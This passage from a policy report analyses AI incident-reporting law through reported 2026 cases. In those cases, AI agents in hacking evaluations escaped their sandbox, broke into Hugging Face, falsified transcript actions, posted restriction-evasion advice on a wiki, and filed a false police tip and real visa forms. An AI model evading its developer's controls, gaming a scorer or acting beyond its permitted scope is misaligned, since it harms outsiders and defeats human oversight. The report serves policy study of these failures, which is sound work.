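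Two models took part in the breach: GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for internal systems.

The dates below come from that report and from Hugging Face's timeline, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises.

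| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to discover that agents have taken control of an internal server, which they take offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
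| 9 July | The agents take their first action against Hugging Face |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, until its security team cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network starts an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
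| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected the intrusion with help from its own AI tools and reported it to law enforcement. The company knew that an AI agent system was responsible, but not which model the system used.

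OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, so it might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI even if OpenAI had kept quiet.

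### When OpenAI knew

OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident two days after the alert of 19 July and one day after it made the connection. That was fast, but OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. A legal deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would depend heavily on which of these signs counted as awareness.

The server takeover that staff found on 5 July looks like a near miss, since OpenAI contained it before any known harm to outsiders. A report filed at a 72-hour deadline would have arrived on 8 July, one day before the agents turned to Hugging Face, and an authority could hardly have acted on it in time. A report about the late-May activity would have given the authority about six weeks to act.

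OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or its significance, although another team had seen it in May. A reporting duty might have forced the two groups to share what they knew, but only if the team that saw the message board had recognised it as reportable.

The public learned the facts in stages. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the breach and the models involved. A week later, it added that the agents had accessed four accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first explained the May activity in an August talk at the Black Hat security conference.

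In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) listed questions that OpenAI had not yet answered, such as how long detection took and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. The August report answered both. Arnold and Llerena doubted that state law required OpenAI to disclose the breach. Even so, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to ask for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop.

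### Two investigations of one breach

OpenAI investigated the breach with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and reported its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
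|---|---|---|
| Scope | How the breach happened, why safeguards failed and what to change | Seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions |
| Events covered | May to July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onward |
| Time | More than five weeks | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
| Access | Its own systems, staff and records | About 1,300 agent transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
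| Main limits | Its review of how staff responded to the early signs was unfinished | No direct access to OpenAI's systems or to the main model |

METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. It found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would also check how they had obtained their answers. This corrected the first public explanation, which OpenAI gave in July, that the agents were after the test's solutions. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of setting up the board.

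In its August account, OpenAI says the same about the scorer. An honest early incident report can thus still be wrong about the cause, which is a good reason for laws to also require a later, fuller report.

The test itself contributed to the breach. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some tasks can't be solved in the way the instructions require, which is a fault in the test, though nobody injected it on purpose. Many agents responded by looking for ways to cheat instead of giving up. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* suggests a partial remedy, since agents in its experiments were far more honest when the prompt named a way to report failure.

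METR understood much more about the intrusion because OpenAI let the investigators return after the planned two days. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, and METR substantially revised its report.

More than 7% of the transcripts in the larger set contained actions that agents had deliberately falsified. All the examples METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler tampering. There was far too much text for three people to read, so METR delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Sol made errors, and its analysis often adopted the agents' point of view. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis, but was not confident that it would have caught them.

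No independent party has published an assessment of the decisions that let the tests continue on 27 June and resume on 7 July. METR's terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation process and its planned fixes. OpenAI described the decisions but said it was still reviewing how staff had handled the early signs. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contained little about decision-making or safety culture. That seems fair, though companies also have the most reason to be discreet about these subjects.

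METR was only partly independent. It took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted in the report. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected how it handled drafting and redactions, but it stands by its findings. Any investigator who needs an invitation faces this problem, which is one argument for making such investigations compulsory.

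### Thousands of messages on a German wiki

OpenAI's agents had already caused trouble on DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for developers. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, they began posting links there on 24 May, and a moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they saw that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ".

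The case became public on 4 September, more than three months after the first posts, because outside researchers found it. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages, including test answers and advice on getting around restrictions, under 3,700 names. According to CTech, Reuters found that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it.

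OpenAI explained that it had put the two cases in different categories. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, for which it had an established response process. It treated the wiki as an example of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI told reporters that the industry had no clear standard for disclosing misalignment and that its own practices needed to expand. SiliconANGLE adds that OpenAI was still notifying other parties its models had affected in lesser ways.

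The distinction makes some sense because the wiki edits did far less damage, but it does little for the moderator, who had to clean up after the agents either way.

### Visa forms and a false murder tip

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed several cases in which its Claude models had acted on real websites during tests or internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases had minimal real-world impact. The company did not name the organisations involved, but it notified each government agency and briefed the White House.

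One agency was the US State Department. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude filed one visa application on the department's website in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them when the error was discovered. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents were supposed to use practice websites but filed the incomplete forms on the live site when the practice sites failed to load.

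A practice site that doesn't load is an ordinary fault that a tester can easily inject. Anthropic could have blocked the practice site on an isolated network and watched what the agent did next. A safe agent would have stopped and reported the problem. This is a rare case where a simple failure-injection test would very probably have exposed the weakness before it affected anyone.

The police tip came from an older and smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a form claiming to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging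 in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. The police learned of it on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police then found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. They called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

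### When somebody else runs the test

Developers do not always run the tests themselves, which can make it harder to see what their models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests built by an outside company. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet.

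Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while preparing material for METR, it found a batch it had missed, which contained the fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Evidence of the January case had been in its records for about seven months, so a rule that only required the company to keep logs would not have helped it find the case sooner.

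In the other case, the tester was the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately left internet access on, which was then its normal practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on the incident on 4 August and no longer allows internet access by default.

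### How long the incidents took to surface

| Incident | First unauthorised action | Tester or developer found it | Public learned of it | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 9 July | 19–20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| German wiki | 24 May | Weeks before 4 September | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Visa applications | May | By 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
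| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Fourth unauthorised access by Claude | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic |
| UK institute's test | July | By 4 August | 4 August | The institute |

Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and another nine to tell the police. A law requiring it to report within three days of discovery would have cut the total from 81 days to 75. Regular searches of the test logs would have saved far more time.

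The public could not rely on the people affected for warnings either. Hugging Face had a security team that could detect the attack and publish an account of it, but the wiki's moderator saw thousands of strange edits, and the police had a false tip in their records without knowing it. To learn of incidents like these, the public depends almost entirely on the company that ran the test or on researchers who happen to look.

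After the visa forms became known, the White House's AI task force told companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately. Cross reports that it called this "not optional". But the task force had existed only a few days, and its demand was not a statute with a reporting threshold, deadline or penalty.

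## California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI

Unlike the White House task force, California, New York and Illinois have written a reporting threshold, a deadline and a penalty into law for developers of the most capable AI models. None of the three laws requires failure injection. The reporting threshold is high, and California officials decided that the Hugging Face breach did not meet it. The state is now planning stricter rules.

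The three statutes are California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315. New York and Illinois copied much of California's text word for word.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
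| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
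| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |

### Which companies the laws cover

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer even if it never releases the model. The company is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

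Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large frontier developers can be fined for failing to report them. The pharmacy agent's supplier, which connects another company's model to a hospital's stock, has no duties under these laws, and neither does the hospital.

The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's universities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California, by contrast, intended its law to apply beyond the state's borders. New York and Illinois also require large developers to register, name their main owners and share the cost of running the scheme.

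### A safety framework that the developer writes

Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. It has to cover ten topics, and these are the most relevant to testing:

- how the developer assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities;
- how it reviews those assessments, and its safeguards, before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
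- how it uses outsiders to check both;
- how it manages the risk that a model in internal use will get around oversight;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

Most of the ten topics concern what a model can do rather than how it behaves when something around it breaks. A developer could cover all of them without disabling a monitor or blocking a website to see what its agents do next. A drill would fit best under incident response, but the developer may describe a response plan that nobody has rehearsed.

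California chose this approach deliberately. In July 2025 a California Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "light-touch" and said it "does not prescribe any particular standards". The bill is a clear case of management-based regulation. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. If a standards body recommended injecting specific faults, the developer would have to explain how it approaches such standards, but it would not have to run the tests.

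Once a developer has published its framework, it must follow it or risk a fine, which gives developers an incentive to make vague promises. Suppose one company writes that it will stop any test within an hour if an agent reaches the internet, and another writes that it will respond appropriately. If both take two days, only the first has clearly violated its framework. New York requires developers to describe their methods "in detail", which gives officials some basis for rejecting the vaguer promise.

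Before releasing a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. A model that stays in the laboratory, like the research model in the Hugging Face breach, needs no summary. Letting outsiders use a model mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as a release.

The laws also cover unreleased models by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. However, they set no minimum standard for those assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only when it assesses a risk, it has an incentive to assess less, or less rigorously.

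SB 53 has few record-keeping rules. A developer that removes sensitive information from a published document must keep the full version for five years, but the law does not require developers to keep test plans, logs or results.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The three laws define a critical safety incident identically, as any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
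2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under further conditions that the laws spell out.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

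These definitions leave out most of the failures that failure injection is meant to find. Suppose a frontier developer ran the pharmacy agent itself, in hundreds of hospitals, and outdated stock counts led to the deaths of 60 patients. The agent would not have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or evaded anyone's control, so the deaths would not count as a materialised catastrophic risk. The developer might have to report them as a loss of control, but the laws don't define that term, and an agent that does its job badly is not an obvious example.

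The definition also excludes some alarming events. Under these laws, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until someone was hurt.

Harm during a test can count as a reportable incident. Only the deception category makes an exception for evaluations, so if a developer lost control of a model during a test and a bystander was injured, the developer would have to report the injury. The reporting duty covers any incident "pertaining to" the developer's models, which should include incidents during tests that somebody else runs.

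### What the authority receives

A report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. If OpenAI had been required to report the Hugging Face breach, it could have written that agents in an internal hacking test had reached the internet and broken into another company's servers. That would arguably have been enough, even though it leaves out the earlier alerts, the number of servers and the cause.

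A developer that learns more about an incident may amend its report but doesn't have to. It also doesn't have to provide a root-cause analysis, which DORA requires in a bank's final report. New York could fix this without a new statute, since the RAISE Act lets the responsible office write rules and consider requiring more information after an incident.

The deadlines differ in what starts them as well as in length. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and a company might argue that it had not discovered a critical safety incident until it finished investigating. The 72 hours in New York and Illinois can start earlier, when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

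The incident reports are exempt from public-records laws, though officials may share them with other parts of government. The public will see only anonymous, combined information in annual reports, which start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because so few companies train frontier models, officials may have to remove most of the useful detail to keep the companies anonymous.

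Members of the public can report incidents too, so the German wiki's moderator could have filed a report. Officials must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from anyone else.

Only the attorney general can sue for fines when a company fails to report. A $1 million fine would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely counts as large.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

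SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force in July 2026. The breach killed and injured nobody and caused nothing like $1 billion of damage, so it could have been reportable only under the deception category. That category has several conditions, all of which must hold:

| Condition | Evidence from the breach | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The model is a frontier model | OpenAI's agents ran on two of its most capable models | Very probably |
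| It "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" | Agents falsified some actions in their transcripts, but the examples METR found were small and obvious | Arguably |
| It does so "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer | Agents got around the sandbox, partly by exploiting an unknown software flaw | Arguably |
| This happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" | OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI | Probably |
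| The manner "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Agents attacked an outside company without human oversight, but the damage was limited | Doubtful |

When Arnold and Llerena analysed the clause in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They suggest the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task. METR's findings in August made deception somewhat more plausible. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, which suggests that they wanted to get improper answers past OpenAI.

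But the law requires that the deception be used to defeat the developer's controls. A model that exploits a software flaw to leave a sandbox gets past those controls, but arguably not by deception. Deceiving Hugging Face wouldn't count, because the clause covers only deception of the developer.

The exclusion for evaluations has a sensible purpose, since developers run tests that tempt a model to deceive them, and a successful test might otherwise trigger a report to the state. The exclusion doesn't fit the Hugging Face breach well, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. Arnold and Llerena accept that the breach arguably fell outside the exclusion, since OpenAI had not designed its test to bring about an attack on a real company.

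The exclusion could be hard to apply in other tests. Suppose a developer switches off one of its monitors to see whether an agent will falsify its logs and leave the sandbox. The agent does both, then breaks into a third party's server. Read literally, the exclusion might cover the whole episode, because the developer designed the test to elicit that behaviour. A better reading would be that the agent left "the context" of the evaluation when it left the sandbox, but no court has decided the point.

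An ordinary injected fault should not give the developer this protection. For example, a tester might block a practice website to see whether an agent stops and asks for help, and the agent might instead use the live site and falsify its logs to hide that. The test was not designed to elicit deception, so the agent's behaviour could be reportable if it met the other conditions.

Arnold and Llerena consider the final condition the hardest to meet. They observe that better hacking skills make a catastrophe more possible, but so do most improvements in AI models. On the other side, the agents appear to have done two of the three things in the definition of catastrophic risk: they carried out a cyberattack without oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the clause requires an increased risk of disaster on a vast scale, and stealing four code repositories is weak evidence of that.

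According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold. That seems a fair reading of the statute, since it was doubtful that the breach met all of its conditions.

A duty to report would not have brought out the basic facts any sooner, because OpenAI told the public on 21 July. If the deadline had run from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, California would have required a report by 4 August, and a law like New York's would have required one by 23 July.

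### How wide the threshold should be

California's legislators wanted to alert officials to serious risks from the most advanced AI systems without burdening smaller companies with less advanced ones. According to a California Assembly analysis from September 2025, the reporting system was meant to track "severe or high-risk events". A narrow reporting threshold keeps the number of reports small enough for an emergency office to read, and it is fairly easy to apply where it depends on death or injury.

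A narrower law is also easier to enact. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, before signing SB 53. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the Illinois bill passed by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, and its modest requirements probably helped. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom was wrong to choose the narrower law.

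Arnold and Llerena's main argument for a wider threshold is that reporting exists to produce information, so it makes little sense to require developers to have that information before they must report. A developer has to investigate before it can tell whether an agent was being deceptive or whether a breach signals a greater risk of catastrophe. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They also suggest covering events that reveal unexpected behaviour, advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or security failures.

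The usual objection, that reporting burdens companies, is weak when a report has only four parts. Arnold and Llerena would reduce the burden further by accepting a brief notice at first and a fuller account once the company has dealt with the problem. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. They would use narrow categories like the present ones only for more demanding disclosures.

Their own categories are weak because a developer can always claim that it expected what happened. A factual trigger would be harder to dispute. For example, a law could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a third party's computer system. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach and all four of the similar cases involving Claude. It probably would not have covered the visa applications or the false murder tip, which agents submitted through forms open to anyone.

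Other US laws fill only part of the gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour during a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if the behaviour leads to no data breach, consumer harm or effect on investors.

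On 22 August, a month after the breach became public, OpenAI asked California for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

The breach has still led to a lawsuit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued on 16 November. He argues that OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) also describes a claim about missing safeguards. California can therefore sue over an event that falls short of the threshold for a four-part report.

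### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

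The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor's signed report describes its methods, assesses the developer's internal controls, states whether the developer has substantially complied, and explains any material departures. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

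This improves on METR's investigation of OpenAI, which depended on an invitation. But the auditor checks whether the company meets the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency, which let the company choose its own tests. If a company promises in its framework to isolate every hacking test from the internet, the auditor can ask for network settings and logs. If it promises only "appropriate" isolation, the auditor has much less to check and no duty to break anything to see whether the isolation holds.

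The audit covers the law's section on frameworks, not its separate section on incident reports. But the framework has to describe how the company identifies incidents, so an auditor could still examine that process and might find an event that staff had wrongly dismissed as too minor to report.

### California's next steps

In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Through the order, he also brought in outside experts to recommend changes to the law and asked how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model.

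The order also told agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 sets up independent verification organisations, which a California Assembly analysis calls "effectively super-auditors" because they can assess whether a system exceeds the legal minimum. AI safety groups supported SB 813, and technology trade associations opposed it.

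*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way out of a dilemma: rules written too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Since then, one of the report's writers has joined California's emergency office, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI.

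Singer and colleagues argue that early decisions, such as how much detail to expect in a framework and how to sort incoming incident reports, will shape California's approach for years. They also conclude that the state will need to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. California's law was meant to generate evidence, but it did not require a report on the best-known AI incident of its first year, and it does not expressly allow the emergency office to inspect test records.

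California's Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would:

- replace companies' own baseline standards with standards set by the state;
- require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment;
- expand incident reporting;
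- require verified plans for containing and shutting down a model, and let the state order a shutdown in an emergency;
- let the state limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

These recommendations are not law, and the announcement includes no new wording for the reporting threshold. But they could bring failure injection into California's rules for the first time. State standards could name the faults that a developer must test, as Regulation 157 does in a limited way for cars. A shutdown plan is also difficult to verify on paper. The convincing test is to start a group of agents on an isolated network, disable the usual controls, and see whether staff can stop every agent in time.

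## The EU's rules for general-purpose models

California officials decided that the Hugging Face breach did not meet their reporting threshold, but OpenAI reported it to the EU under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. These rules are separate from those for high-risk systems and have applied since August 2025. They require much fuller reports than California does, but it is less clear which incidents they cover, especially when the harm happens during a test.

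### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly those capable enough to harm public health, security or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and document the tests;
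- assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model;
- track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Adversarial testing is essentially red-teaming, so a developer can comply without injecting an ordinary fault, such as a monitor that has stopped working or an outdated reply. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), a voluntary 2025 guide to complying with the Act, gives the details. It suggests repeating an evaluation with stronger or weaker safeguards to show that the evaluation is sound, but only as one example in a long list. A developer could do this by running the same hacking test with a network monitor switched on and then off, which would be failure injection.

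Developers that sign the Code must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The AI Office can ask to see it.

### Deadlines and reports under the Code

Article 55 does not set a number of days for reporting incidents. The deadlines that Fortune attributes to it come from the Code's Commitment 9:

| What the model's involvement led to | Latest time for the first report |
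|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July. If the breach was reportable, the schedule would have been as follows:

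| Report | Contents | Deadline | For the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model involved, evidence of its role, the company's response, and any advice to the authorities | 5 days | 25 July |
| Intermediate | Updates, and more of the final report's contents as they become available | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved | 22 August, if the initial report arrived on 25 July |
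| Final | All of the above, a root-cause analysis, and related patterns such as data on near misses | 60 days after the incident is resolved | Depends on when OpenAI resolved it |

An incident is resolved once the company has repaired the harm where possible and taken steps to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company is the first to judge whether it has done this, so a slow company could delay its final report for months, though it would still have to send an update every four weeks.

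The Code calls for an account of the chain of events, whereas California asks for a short, plain statement. For the breach, that chain arguably included the agents' message board and the server takeover that came before the attack. But a company only has to report what it knows, and the leaders who handled the takeover didn't know about the message board, so an honest first report could have left the board out.

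Commitment 9 also requires companies to look for incidents by checking police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other outsiders how to report problems. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, so the Commission wants companies to start tracking beforehand. Companies must keep their incident records for at least five years.

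### What signing the Code changes

OpenAI has signed the whole Code. A signatory can point to the Code when the AI Office asks how it complies, and AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* says this brings less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance. The Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. Reporting carries less legal risk because, under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

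According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. It also does not give a company the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would. Companies that decline to sign must still comply with Article 55, but can do so in other ways.

Suppose two companies, only one of which has signed the Code, each report a cyberattack nine days after learning that their models were involved. The signatory has missed the Code's five-day deadline, while the other company can argue that nine days was not an undue delay under Article 55. The AI Office would still have to show that the signatory had broken Article 55, though the missed deadline would be strong evidence.

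### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Whether they are right depends on which model was involved, whether the Act exempts the test, and whether the harm was serious enough.

Article 55's duties begin once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The research model that did most of the damage was never released, so the case for a duty to report rests on GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that also took part. Sol's smaller role should be enough to trigger that duty, because Commitment 9 also covers a model's indirect involvement. The Code also counts versions without safeguards as part of the same model, so OpenAI could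 not easily claim to have tested a different one.

This assumes that Sol was on the EU market by July. The Commission declined to say which versions are available there (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If OpenAI had tested only the research model, the same attack might not have been reportable.

The exemption for research and testing covers work done before a model goes on the market, so it should not protect tests of a model already on sale. Article 55 also requires companies to test for dangerous abilities, as OpenAI's hacking test did. It would be odd if the law required an evaluation but did not require a report when the evaluation hurt someone. The exemption is a much better defence for a model that stays in the laboratory.

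Harm is the hardest part to establish, because a serious incident must lead to a harm listed in the Act. The theft of Hugging Face's private code is not clearly serious harm to property, because copying code does not stop its owner from using it. The theft of personal data might breach fundamental rights, but the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, which interprets the same definition, counts only large-scale interference with those rights.

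The Code's five-day deadline seems to solve this problem, since it names cyberattacks. But the Code also says that the Act's definitions prevail over its own, and the Act's list of harms doesn't mention cyberattacks. There are two ways to read this:

- A serious cyberattack is a serious incident in its own right. The other deadlines closely follow the Act's list of harms, which suggests that the drafters added cyberattacks as a separate category.
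- The deadline only applies to a cyberattack that also causes one of the harms on the Act's list. For example, an attack that destroyed a company's servers would have to be reported in five days instead of 15.

The first reading fits the Code's purpose better, but the second is closer to the definitions clause. OpenAI's report does not show which reading is correct, because a cautious company might report an incident it thought fell below the threshold.

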